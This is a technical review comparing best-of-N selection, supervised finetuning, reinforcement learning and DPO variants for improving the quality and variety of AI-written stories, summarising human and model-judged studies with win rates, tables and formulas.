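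The least realistic assumption may be that the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. If the judge systematically overrates a bad feature, such as padding, a large $N$ can make the stories worse, as in the earlier section on flawed reward models.

A test with human readers suggests that the 78% accuracy figure is too optimistic for AI-written stories. If the LitBench model were that accurate, the story it scored highest out of 64 should be better than the one it scored lowest more than 99% of the time. Readers preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. Either the model was much less accurate on these stories, which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote, or the stories differed too little for readers to agree on which was better.

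## Which method yields better stories?

The evidence doesn't support a ranking of the four methods for stories. In the studies below, people never compared stories written from the same prompts by best-of-N from a base model, SFT, RLHF and DPO. Reinforcement learning has the clearest results with human readers. In two studies, they preferred the trained model's stories to those of the model it started from more than 70% of the time. Best-of-N sampling has also improved literary prose when researchers trained the judge specifically for that task. Supervised finetuning has produced both impressive and poor writing, depending on the data and the task. Researchers have hardly tested DPO on stories with human readers.

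### Selecting among drafts and edits

The most informative human test of selection used edited paragraphs. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, they sampled 20 edited versions from a copy of the same model finetuned on professional writers' edits. They discarded any version that scored below the draft and used their reward model to select the best of the rest. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the selected edit. Three writers ranked each set, for a total of 300 rankings.

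The selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Editing with a finetuned model helped a little by itself, but selection accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement. Selection's true share may be larger, because the random edit had also passed the filter.

When comparing two versions, the writers agreed with the reward model about which was better 66% of the time, the study's best-known figure. Agreement rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point on the ten-point scale. The average ranks imply that the selected edit won roughly 70% of its comparisons with the other two versions.

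In one example, a narrator remembers handing a first novel to their father. The draft ends by calling the father's belief a compass, and it scored 3.3. The random edit keeps that metaphor and scored 4.4. The selected edit is shorter, omits the metaphor and scored 6.8. The writers' ranking of the three versions matched the order of the scores. Selection matched the writers' preferences best on fiction and on GPT-4o's drafts, possibly because the reward model's training data was mostly fiction and included no text by Llama.

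Xia and colleagues tested selection on whole stories. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Several reward models then each chose one story per premise. StoryReward, the team's own model, made a worse choice than its rival in fewer than 30% of cases. The test shows that the choice of reward model matters, but it doesn't measure how much best-of-16 improves on a single story, because it only compares reward models with each other.

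With the wrong judge, selection may achieve very little, as in the test by Fein and colleagues described in the previous section.

### Finetuning on stories and books

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,000 popular human-written stories from Reddit. GPT-5.5 then compared the model's stories with human ones on 200 new prompts. Finetuning lowered the model's win rate. The finetuned model's stories looked human on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops.

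The team's explanation is that errors compound. SFT trains the model to continue human-written text, but when the model writes a story, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A small mistake creates a context unlike the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

SFT has worked much better for imitating a particular author in a short passage. In the experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 28 trained writers competed with three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. The judges, 28 experts and 131 lay readers, did not know who or what had written each passage. When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. When a model had been finetuned on an author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI passages in both conditions.

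An earlier paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, reports the same reversal among experts. It attributes the reversal to the loss of clichés and other typical features of AI writing. The two papers appear to describe the same writers and judges, so they should probably count as one experiment.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Damani's team. The passages had at most about 450 words, so errors had less room to build up than in a full story. The finetuned model was a version of ChatGPT, which is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each author's books also form a more consistent set of examples than stories by thousands of Reddit users. The experiment shows that SFT can produce excellent short imitations, but it did not test whether selection or reinforcement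 learning would have done as well.

### Reinforcement learning with a specialised judge

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories. Each prompt described the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. The model had already been trained on about 30 billion extra tokens of story text, and the team had finetuned it on roughly 5,000 excerpts from published novels. They then trained it with GRPO, using a generative reward model that analyses two continuations before choosing the better one.

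People compared the resulting stories with those of three other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Trained model preferred | Tie | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model it started from | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

None of the comparisons directly pair the ordinary reinforcement learning model with the SFT model, but the Bradley-Terry estimate is that it would win about 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. With 300 prompts per comparison, that is hard to distinguish from no improvement. A weak result is to be expected, because the ordinary reward model agreed with professional screenwriters on only 54% of story pairs, compared with 68% for the generative reward model.

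Li's team also ran a comparison that changed only the reward model. People preferred the version trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of reward model mattered, though the two differed in accuracy as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The result contrasts with the October 2026 study of online DPO described earlier, in which training with judges that reasoned usually produced worse story models. That study used a model to rate the stories, while Li's team used people.

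In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. They used no human preference data and no stronger model. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories. The judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat.

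Training first rewarded stories for fitting the prompt, then added a new criterion every 100 steps, such as plot coherence or emotional resonance. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half. The team added criteria gradually because, in a separate experiment with a single criterion, stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. This is the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

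Three annotators with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 66% to 75%), and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They also preferred the trained model on each of six qualities, with rates ranging from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity.

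With GPT-5.2 as judge on a separate set of prompts, the trained model beat its starting model 73.9% of the time. Ordinary training that gave each story an absolute score against a fixed list of criteria reached 57.5%. Training on pairwise comparisons with all the criteria present from the start reached 69.6%, so comparing stories directly may explain most of the improvement. These figures are imprecise because GPT-5.2's 280 verdicts in each test came from judging the same 40 pairs seven times each, so a gap of four points could easily be chance.

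### Adding human examples to the reward

After SFT had failed to improve their model's stories, Damani and colleagues continued training it by reinforcement learning, in which human stories also influenced the reward. One model judged whether each new story was better than a human-written one. A second model, called a discriminator, learned to tell human stories from the trained model's. The reward was

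$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{story } y \text{ beats the human story}] \times D(y),$$

where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the story. A story that loses earns nothing, however human it looks. A winning story earns 0.3 if the discriminator gives it a 30% chance of being human, and 0.8 if the chance is 80%. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so it can penalise a new habit once the habit becomes common.

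The discriminator took short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone as input. When given the stories themselves, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training.

The method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Reinforcement learning without the discriminator scored slightly higher, but GPT-5.5 rated about 30% of its stories as overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Training with the discriminator alone barely changed the win rate. Imitation therefore helped control the style, but the improvement in quality came almost entirely from the judge's preferences.

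GPT-5.5 still picked the human story in nearly four out of five comparisons. The human stories were popular and the model was small, so this is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do. No people judged these stories, and readers might disagree with GPT-5.5 about how much the stories improved and how good their style is.

### DPO with bonuses for creativity

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed how much each preference pair counts in DPO. They multiplied the loss for a pair by

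$$w = \lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma,$$

where $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ score the preferred answer's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficients $\lambda$ set the importance of each score. Surprise, for example, measures how improbable another language model finds the answer. A pair with an unusual winner therefore affects training more than a pair with a predictable one.

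The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first with SFT, then on 42,058 preference pairs taken from people's answers to creativity tests. When people judged which of two texts was more creative, the variant that rewarded novelty, diversity and surprise did better than SFT, ordinary DPO, the original Llama model and GPT-4o. Adding the quality score made the results slightly worse.

This is weak evidence about stories. The texts came from only four sentence-completion prompts. The 320 comparisons covered five variants and four baselines, or about 16 for each pairing. If a variant won 12 of 16, its true win rate could plausibly be from 50% to 90%. Participants judged creativity rather than overall quality.

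Automatic measures of quality gave conflicting results for SFT. The SFT model had the lowest quality score on the team's own tasks, but it scored higher than the DPO variants on NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark that includes creative writing. The study therefore supports using DPO to make short answers more creative, but doesn't establish that DPO produces better prose than SFT.

### Selection and reinforcement learning from one model

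Motwani and colleagues come closest to comparing selection with training. Before the reinforcement learning, they had the starting model write $N$ stories, compare every pair and return the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 chose the winning story over a single ordinary one more than half the time, even with $N = 2$. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. However, comparing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, since 16 stories require 120 comparisons.

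The paper also derives a connection between the two methods. Suppose that two random stories differ in quality by $|\Delta|$, and that the judge picks the better one with probability $q$. Choosing between two stories then raises expected quality by

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\big].$$

If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, however much they differ, then $G$ is 0.04. If every story is equally good, or the judge is no better than chance, $G$ is zero.

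Now suppose that each story's reward is its chance of beating another story from the current model, according to the same judge. If one training step reaches the RLHF optimum for this reward, with the current model as the reference model and $\eta = 1/\beta$, then for small $\eta$ the average quality rises by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,G.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, one step achieves a tenth of the gain from best-of-2. Many steps can add up to a much larger gain, but only while $G$ stays positive as the model changes. Training stops helping if the stories become equally good or the judge can no longer rank them, and it does harm if the judge starts ranking the worse ones higher. A successful test of best-of-2 therefore suggests that training with the same judge will help at first, but it doesn't show how much the stories will eventually improve.

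By the rough calculation in the previous section, best-of-16 with a judge that is right on 65% of pairs would beat a random story 72% of the time, close to the 70.5% that human annotators gave the trained model. In practice, selection would need a somewhat better judge to match the trained model, because the calculation assumes that readers always prefer the better story, and Motwani's annotators often disagreed. Such a judge seems achievable, so these results don't show that training produces better stories than selection.

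### Comparing results across studies

| Study | Method | Compared with | Judges | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Best of 20 edits | First draft and random edit | Nine professional writers | 300 rankings |
| Xia and colleagues | Best of 16 stories | Other reward models' choices | Human annotators | About 100 premises |
| Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | SFT model and two others | People | 300 prompts |
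| Motwani and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Instruction-tuned starting model | Three annotators | 500 pairs each |
| Damani and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with human examples | Human stories | GPT-5.5 | 200 prompts |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | DPO with creativity bonuses | SFT, DPO and two others | People | 320 comparisons |

A win rate depends on both the method and the baseline. By GPT-5.2's judgement, Motwani's trained 4-billion-parameter model beat its starting model 73.9% of the time, but beat the untrained 8-billion-parameter version only 40% of the time. A developer who cared only about quality would have done better to use the larger model without this training. Li's 72.4% and Motwani's 70.5% were also measured against very different models, so comparing them doesn't establish which training method is better.

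The results also depend on which model judges the stories. On another set of prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred Motwani's trained model to the starting model in 69.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 in 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2%. When Claude scored the stories one at a time, it rated the trained model slightly lower than the starting model. A ten-point difference between two studies could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

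Differences in the prompts could also explain why the studies' results differ. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a version of their reward model to score passages that several language models wrote from short and detailed prompts. With prompts of about 30 words, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With prompts of about 180 words, the newer models reached about 7.0. Li's prompts supplied characters and an outline, while many of the other prompts left the model to invent most of the story. A method that improves the prose of a planned scene might do little to improve the idea behind a story.

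Still, two human tests suggest that a good judge of preferences can improve literary prose beyond what SFT alone achieves, whether it is used to select the text or to train the model. In Chakrabarty's study, selecting an edit worked better than taking a random one from the same finetuned model. In Li's study, reinforcement learning improved on the SFT model it started from.

The selection studies in the table all used models already trained to follow instructions, so they don't show whether best-of-N from a base model could replace finetuning for fiction.

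A direct test would start from one base model, use the same preference data for every method, and have readers compare stories written from the same prompts. It would need many readers, because a study needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% between two methods. Four methods form six pairs, so a full comparison would take about 4,700, more than nine times as many story pairs as each of Motwani's annotators read.

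## Which method keeps a model's writing varied?

Post-training, meaning all the finetuning after pretraining, usually makes a model's stories better but more alike. Base models write the most varied text, though people tend to like it less. Best-of-N also narrows the range of answers, but only to a limited extent, which depends on which answers the reward model scores highly. Changes to DPO's loss can preserve much of the variety that ordinary preference training removes.

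### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

A model lacks variety within a prompt if, for example, sixteen requests for a story about a lost glove all produce a happy reunion with the owner. It can also lack variety across prompts, such as by ending every story with a moral, whether the story is about gloves, kings or lighthouses.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define both in terms of a measure $D$ that scores any set of texts. If $O_i$ is a set of answers to prompt $i$, and there are $M$ prompts, then

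$$\text{within} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across} = D\big(\{\text{one answer to each prompt}\}\big).$$

These are common choices for $D$:

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | Counts different sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length |
| Semantic distance | Turns each text into an embedding and subtracts the average cosine similarity from 1 |
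| Vendi score | Converts the similarities into an effective number of different texts, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if sixteen have nothing in common |
| Logical diversity | Uses a classifier to check how often texts contradict each other and how often one implies another |

Other measures of variety don't use embeddings. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) compresses all the answers as one file, which shrinks more if the answers repeat each other. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses a base model to measure how surprising each answer is given the ones before it.

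### SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 compared

Kirk's team made the most direct early comparison of SFT, RLHF and best-of-N. They used versions of LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. On Reddit summaries, best-of-16 beat RLHF, which beat SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which the models had not trained on, and quality fell by about the same amount for all three methods. The reward model was almost as accurate on news as on Reddit posts (71.6% against 75.8%), so the team attributes best-of-16's decline to the SFT model that supplied its samples. On general instructions, RLHF came first and best-of-16 second. RLHF also did best on multi-step instructions, the prompts least like its training data.

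RLHF greatly reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. In a parallel experiment with OPT, an older model family from Meta, the semantic distance between summaries of one post was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF at the largest model size. Between summaries of different posts, the distance was 0.73 for both SFT and RLHF, and 0.71 for best-of-64. With LLaMA, answers to different prompts varied slightly less after RLHF than after SFT, while best-of-16 answers varied at least as much as SFT answers on two of three measures. Using a reward model therefore doesn't by itself make answers to different prompts alike.

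The paper's tables don't show how much best-of-N's answers to the same prompt vary, which is where selection should have its largest effect. The measures also showed no meaningful differences between the models that followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures work poorly on long answers, so the results may not carry over to stories.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 1 made outputs for the same prompt less varied and generally lowered their quality, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the more varied SFT model.

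### At which stage do newer models lose variety?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety among 16 answers to each prompt after each training stage of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the average change in semantic distance over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
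|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

How much variety each stage removes seems to depend on the training data as well as the method. The Think version's SFT data came from two teacher models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. However, the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model, so it lost less variety partly because the second round of SFT restored some.

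On story prompts from Reddit, the base model's Vendi score was 6.9 out of a possible 16. Both finished versions scored only about 2.6, but GPT-4.1-mini chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons, probably because none of their rewards concerned creative writing.

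The finished models repeated similar content in varied wording. In the Think version, the distinct-phrase score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would wrongly conclude that training had made the stories more varied.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions: Meta's Instruct model, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full training. West and Potts asked each model for 1,500 random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, although 7 was the most common. The post-trained models chose 7 far more often, and Llama Instruct chose it most of the time. Tülu after SFT was the least skewed of the post-trained models.

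When asked for ten random numbers at once, the trained models usually gave ten different ones. The base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

The models then played games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and played the move that beat the model's most likely one. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The game scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models. The last three columns show the number of wins in four poetry contests.

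| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek | Most original poem | Most pleasant poem | Preferred poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71 | | | |
| Base | −15 | +51 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21 | +6 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tülu after DPO | −34 | −30 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tülu, full training | −34 | −34 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama Instruct | −50 | −38 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

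In the poetry contests, three models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest had five poems per model, and people compared random pairs on originality, pleasantness or overall preference, making 720 comparisons in all. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic. If each model had an equal chance of winning, the base model would win all four topics about once in 81 tries. But the study covered only four topics and one very short form, so it is limited evidence about creative writing in general.

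People tended to prefer more pleasant poems (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but not more original ones (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, yet one won a preference contest. This suggests the base model wrote a few well-liked poems among many that people disliked, which is promising for methods that select the best of several samples. However, West and Potts did not test best-of-N, and a reward model trained on ordinary preferences might reject the most original poems.

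### How selection changes variety

Suppose a model writes stories about a lost glove using five different plots, each 20% of the time, and a writer runs best-of-N repeatedly on the same prompt. The table shows the effective number of plots among the returned stories. This number equals the Vendi score if we treat stories with the same plot as identical and stories with different plots as completely different.

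| Reward model's taste | $N=1$ | $N=4$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the prose and ignores the plot | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Adds one standard deviation to the score of one plot | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Always ranks the plots in the same order | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

In the middle row, the favoured plot's share grows from 20% to 38% at $N = 4$ and 56% at $N = 16$. In the last row, its share at $N = 16$ is 97%. The same $N$ can therefore leave the variety of plots unchanged or almost eliminate it.

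Unlike RLHF, best-of-N has a fixed limit on how much variety it can lose for a given $N$, because its KL divergence is limited. If a model's kinds of story are all equally likely, best-of-N can shrink their effective number by at most a factor of $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is 1.9 for $N = 4$ and 6.3 for $N = 16$, whichever kinds the reward model scores highest. A model that writes 1,000 equally likely kinds of story would keep an effective number of at least about 160 under best-of-16.

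Best-of-N selection may do less harm to variety across prompts, because each prompt has its own pool of candidates. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that the ratio of distinct words to total words across prompts rose slightly with best-of-2, for example from 0.1000 to 0.1034. This result doesn't rule out a problem at larger $N$. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with a moral, selection would still favour those responses on every prompt.

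### Do judges prefer predictable stories?

Best-of-N sampling would reduce variety especially sharply if the reward model favoured predictable writing. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, annotators systematically favour familiar text, which is a major reason models lose variety in post-training. A reward model trained on those annotators' choices could learn to score familiar text higher too.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the September 2026 study, used two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, to test whether post-training gives language models this taste. The researchers measured a story's predictability by the probability that another family's base model gave to each token. After SFT, stories were less surprising per token than the base model's, by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr. DPO did not reduce surprise any further.

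Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. When the judges were asked which story was better, training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. The study can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability, because it used only ten prompts. Each pair also combined stories from two training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories by more fully trained models. The judges were ordinary language models, so the result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on preference pairs would favour familiar text.

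The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Zephyr after SFT chose a story with its words in scrambled order over the intact story 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better". A developer who used such a judge to select for creativity could therefore end up with nonsense.

The researchers also tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable without making them worse. Asking for an improbable story had no measurable effect. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. In a small blind test, four of these stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the four ordinary stories all scored 5.

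### Training that protects variety

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO to learn more from unusual winners. They multiply each pair's loss by the winner's deviation $\delta_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta_w \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Deviation is a story's average distance from the other stories for the same prompt, in content, style or both. The team turns deviations into weights by rescaling them so that the smallest is zero and they add up to the number of stories. Four stories with average distances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 would get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Pairs in which either of the two most typical stories was preferred would have no effect on training.

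The team made the same change to ORPO, a method that starts from a base model and needs no reference model. ORPO's loss combines an SFT term on the preferred answer with a term that raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one. The diversified version multiplies both terms by $\delta_w$.

One study trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on human-written Reddit stories, using votes as preferences. A reward model trained on the votes then scored four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. SFT models had the lowest quality scores. DPO raised quality more than ORPO but often left less variety. The diversified versions of both methods increased variety, usually with little or no loss of quality. The best Llama model, which used deviation in both content and style, scored almost as high as GPT-4o, and its stories were nearly as varied in content as the human ones.

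Five of the researchers then compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model wrote them. The remaining votes in each comparison were undecided.

| Diversified DPO compared with | More varied set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Ordinary DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The quality lead over ordinary DPO was not statistically significant. The raters also read only summaries, so they could judge the variety and appeal of the content but not of the prose.

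Diversified DPO needs several answers to each prompt. Quality dropped when each prompt had at most four, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or choosing better winners fixed this but made the writing somewhat less varied. It was still more varied than the writing of models trained with DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization*, which keeps unusual winners and typical losers and discards other answers.

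A different approach combines text from a base model and its post-trained version. The method in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) requires running both models and chooses between them at each token. It produced more varied plots than the post-trained model at similar quality. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) instead finetuned a single model on 12,000 such mixed texts. They marked the passages from the base model so that the finetuned model would learn when to switch styles.

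With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the Vendi score from 2.9 to 4.7. The plots also differed more, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn one story's chain of events into another's. In the study's human comparisons, people rated the new stories more creative than those from the ordinary post-trained models 70.3% of the time. However, automatic scores for coherence and relevance fell in all five models tested, with relevance dropping by 0.3 to 0.8 on a five-point scale.

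### A base model with a good selector

A base model offers the widest range of stories, and a reward model could discard the bad ones. In the Olmo results, the finished models' stories beat the base model's about 97% of the time. Best-of-N with a perfect judge would need $N = 32$ samples to match that win rate. With a judge that is right on 78% of pairs, it would need several hundred, under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier for imperfect judges.

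Best-of-32 selection could also remove the base model's advantage in variety. If the model's kinds of story were equally likely, selection could reduce their effective number by a factor of up to 12, while post-training reduced Olmo's Vendi score by a factor of 2.7. A judge that scored only the quality of the prose would preserve the full range of plots. The case for a base model therefore depends on finding a judge that recognises good writing without favouring a particular kind of story.

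No study here compares a base model plus a selector with diversified DPO. For a service that writes many stories, diversified DPO is better supported by evidence and needs only one answer per request. The service's developer could add best-of-4, which would reduce variety relatively little. A base model makes more sense for a writer who wants a few unusual pieces and will choose among the drafts personally, since the writer's judgment then replaces the reward model's scores.
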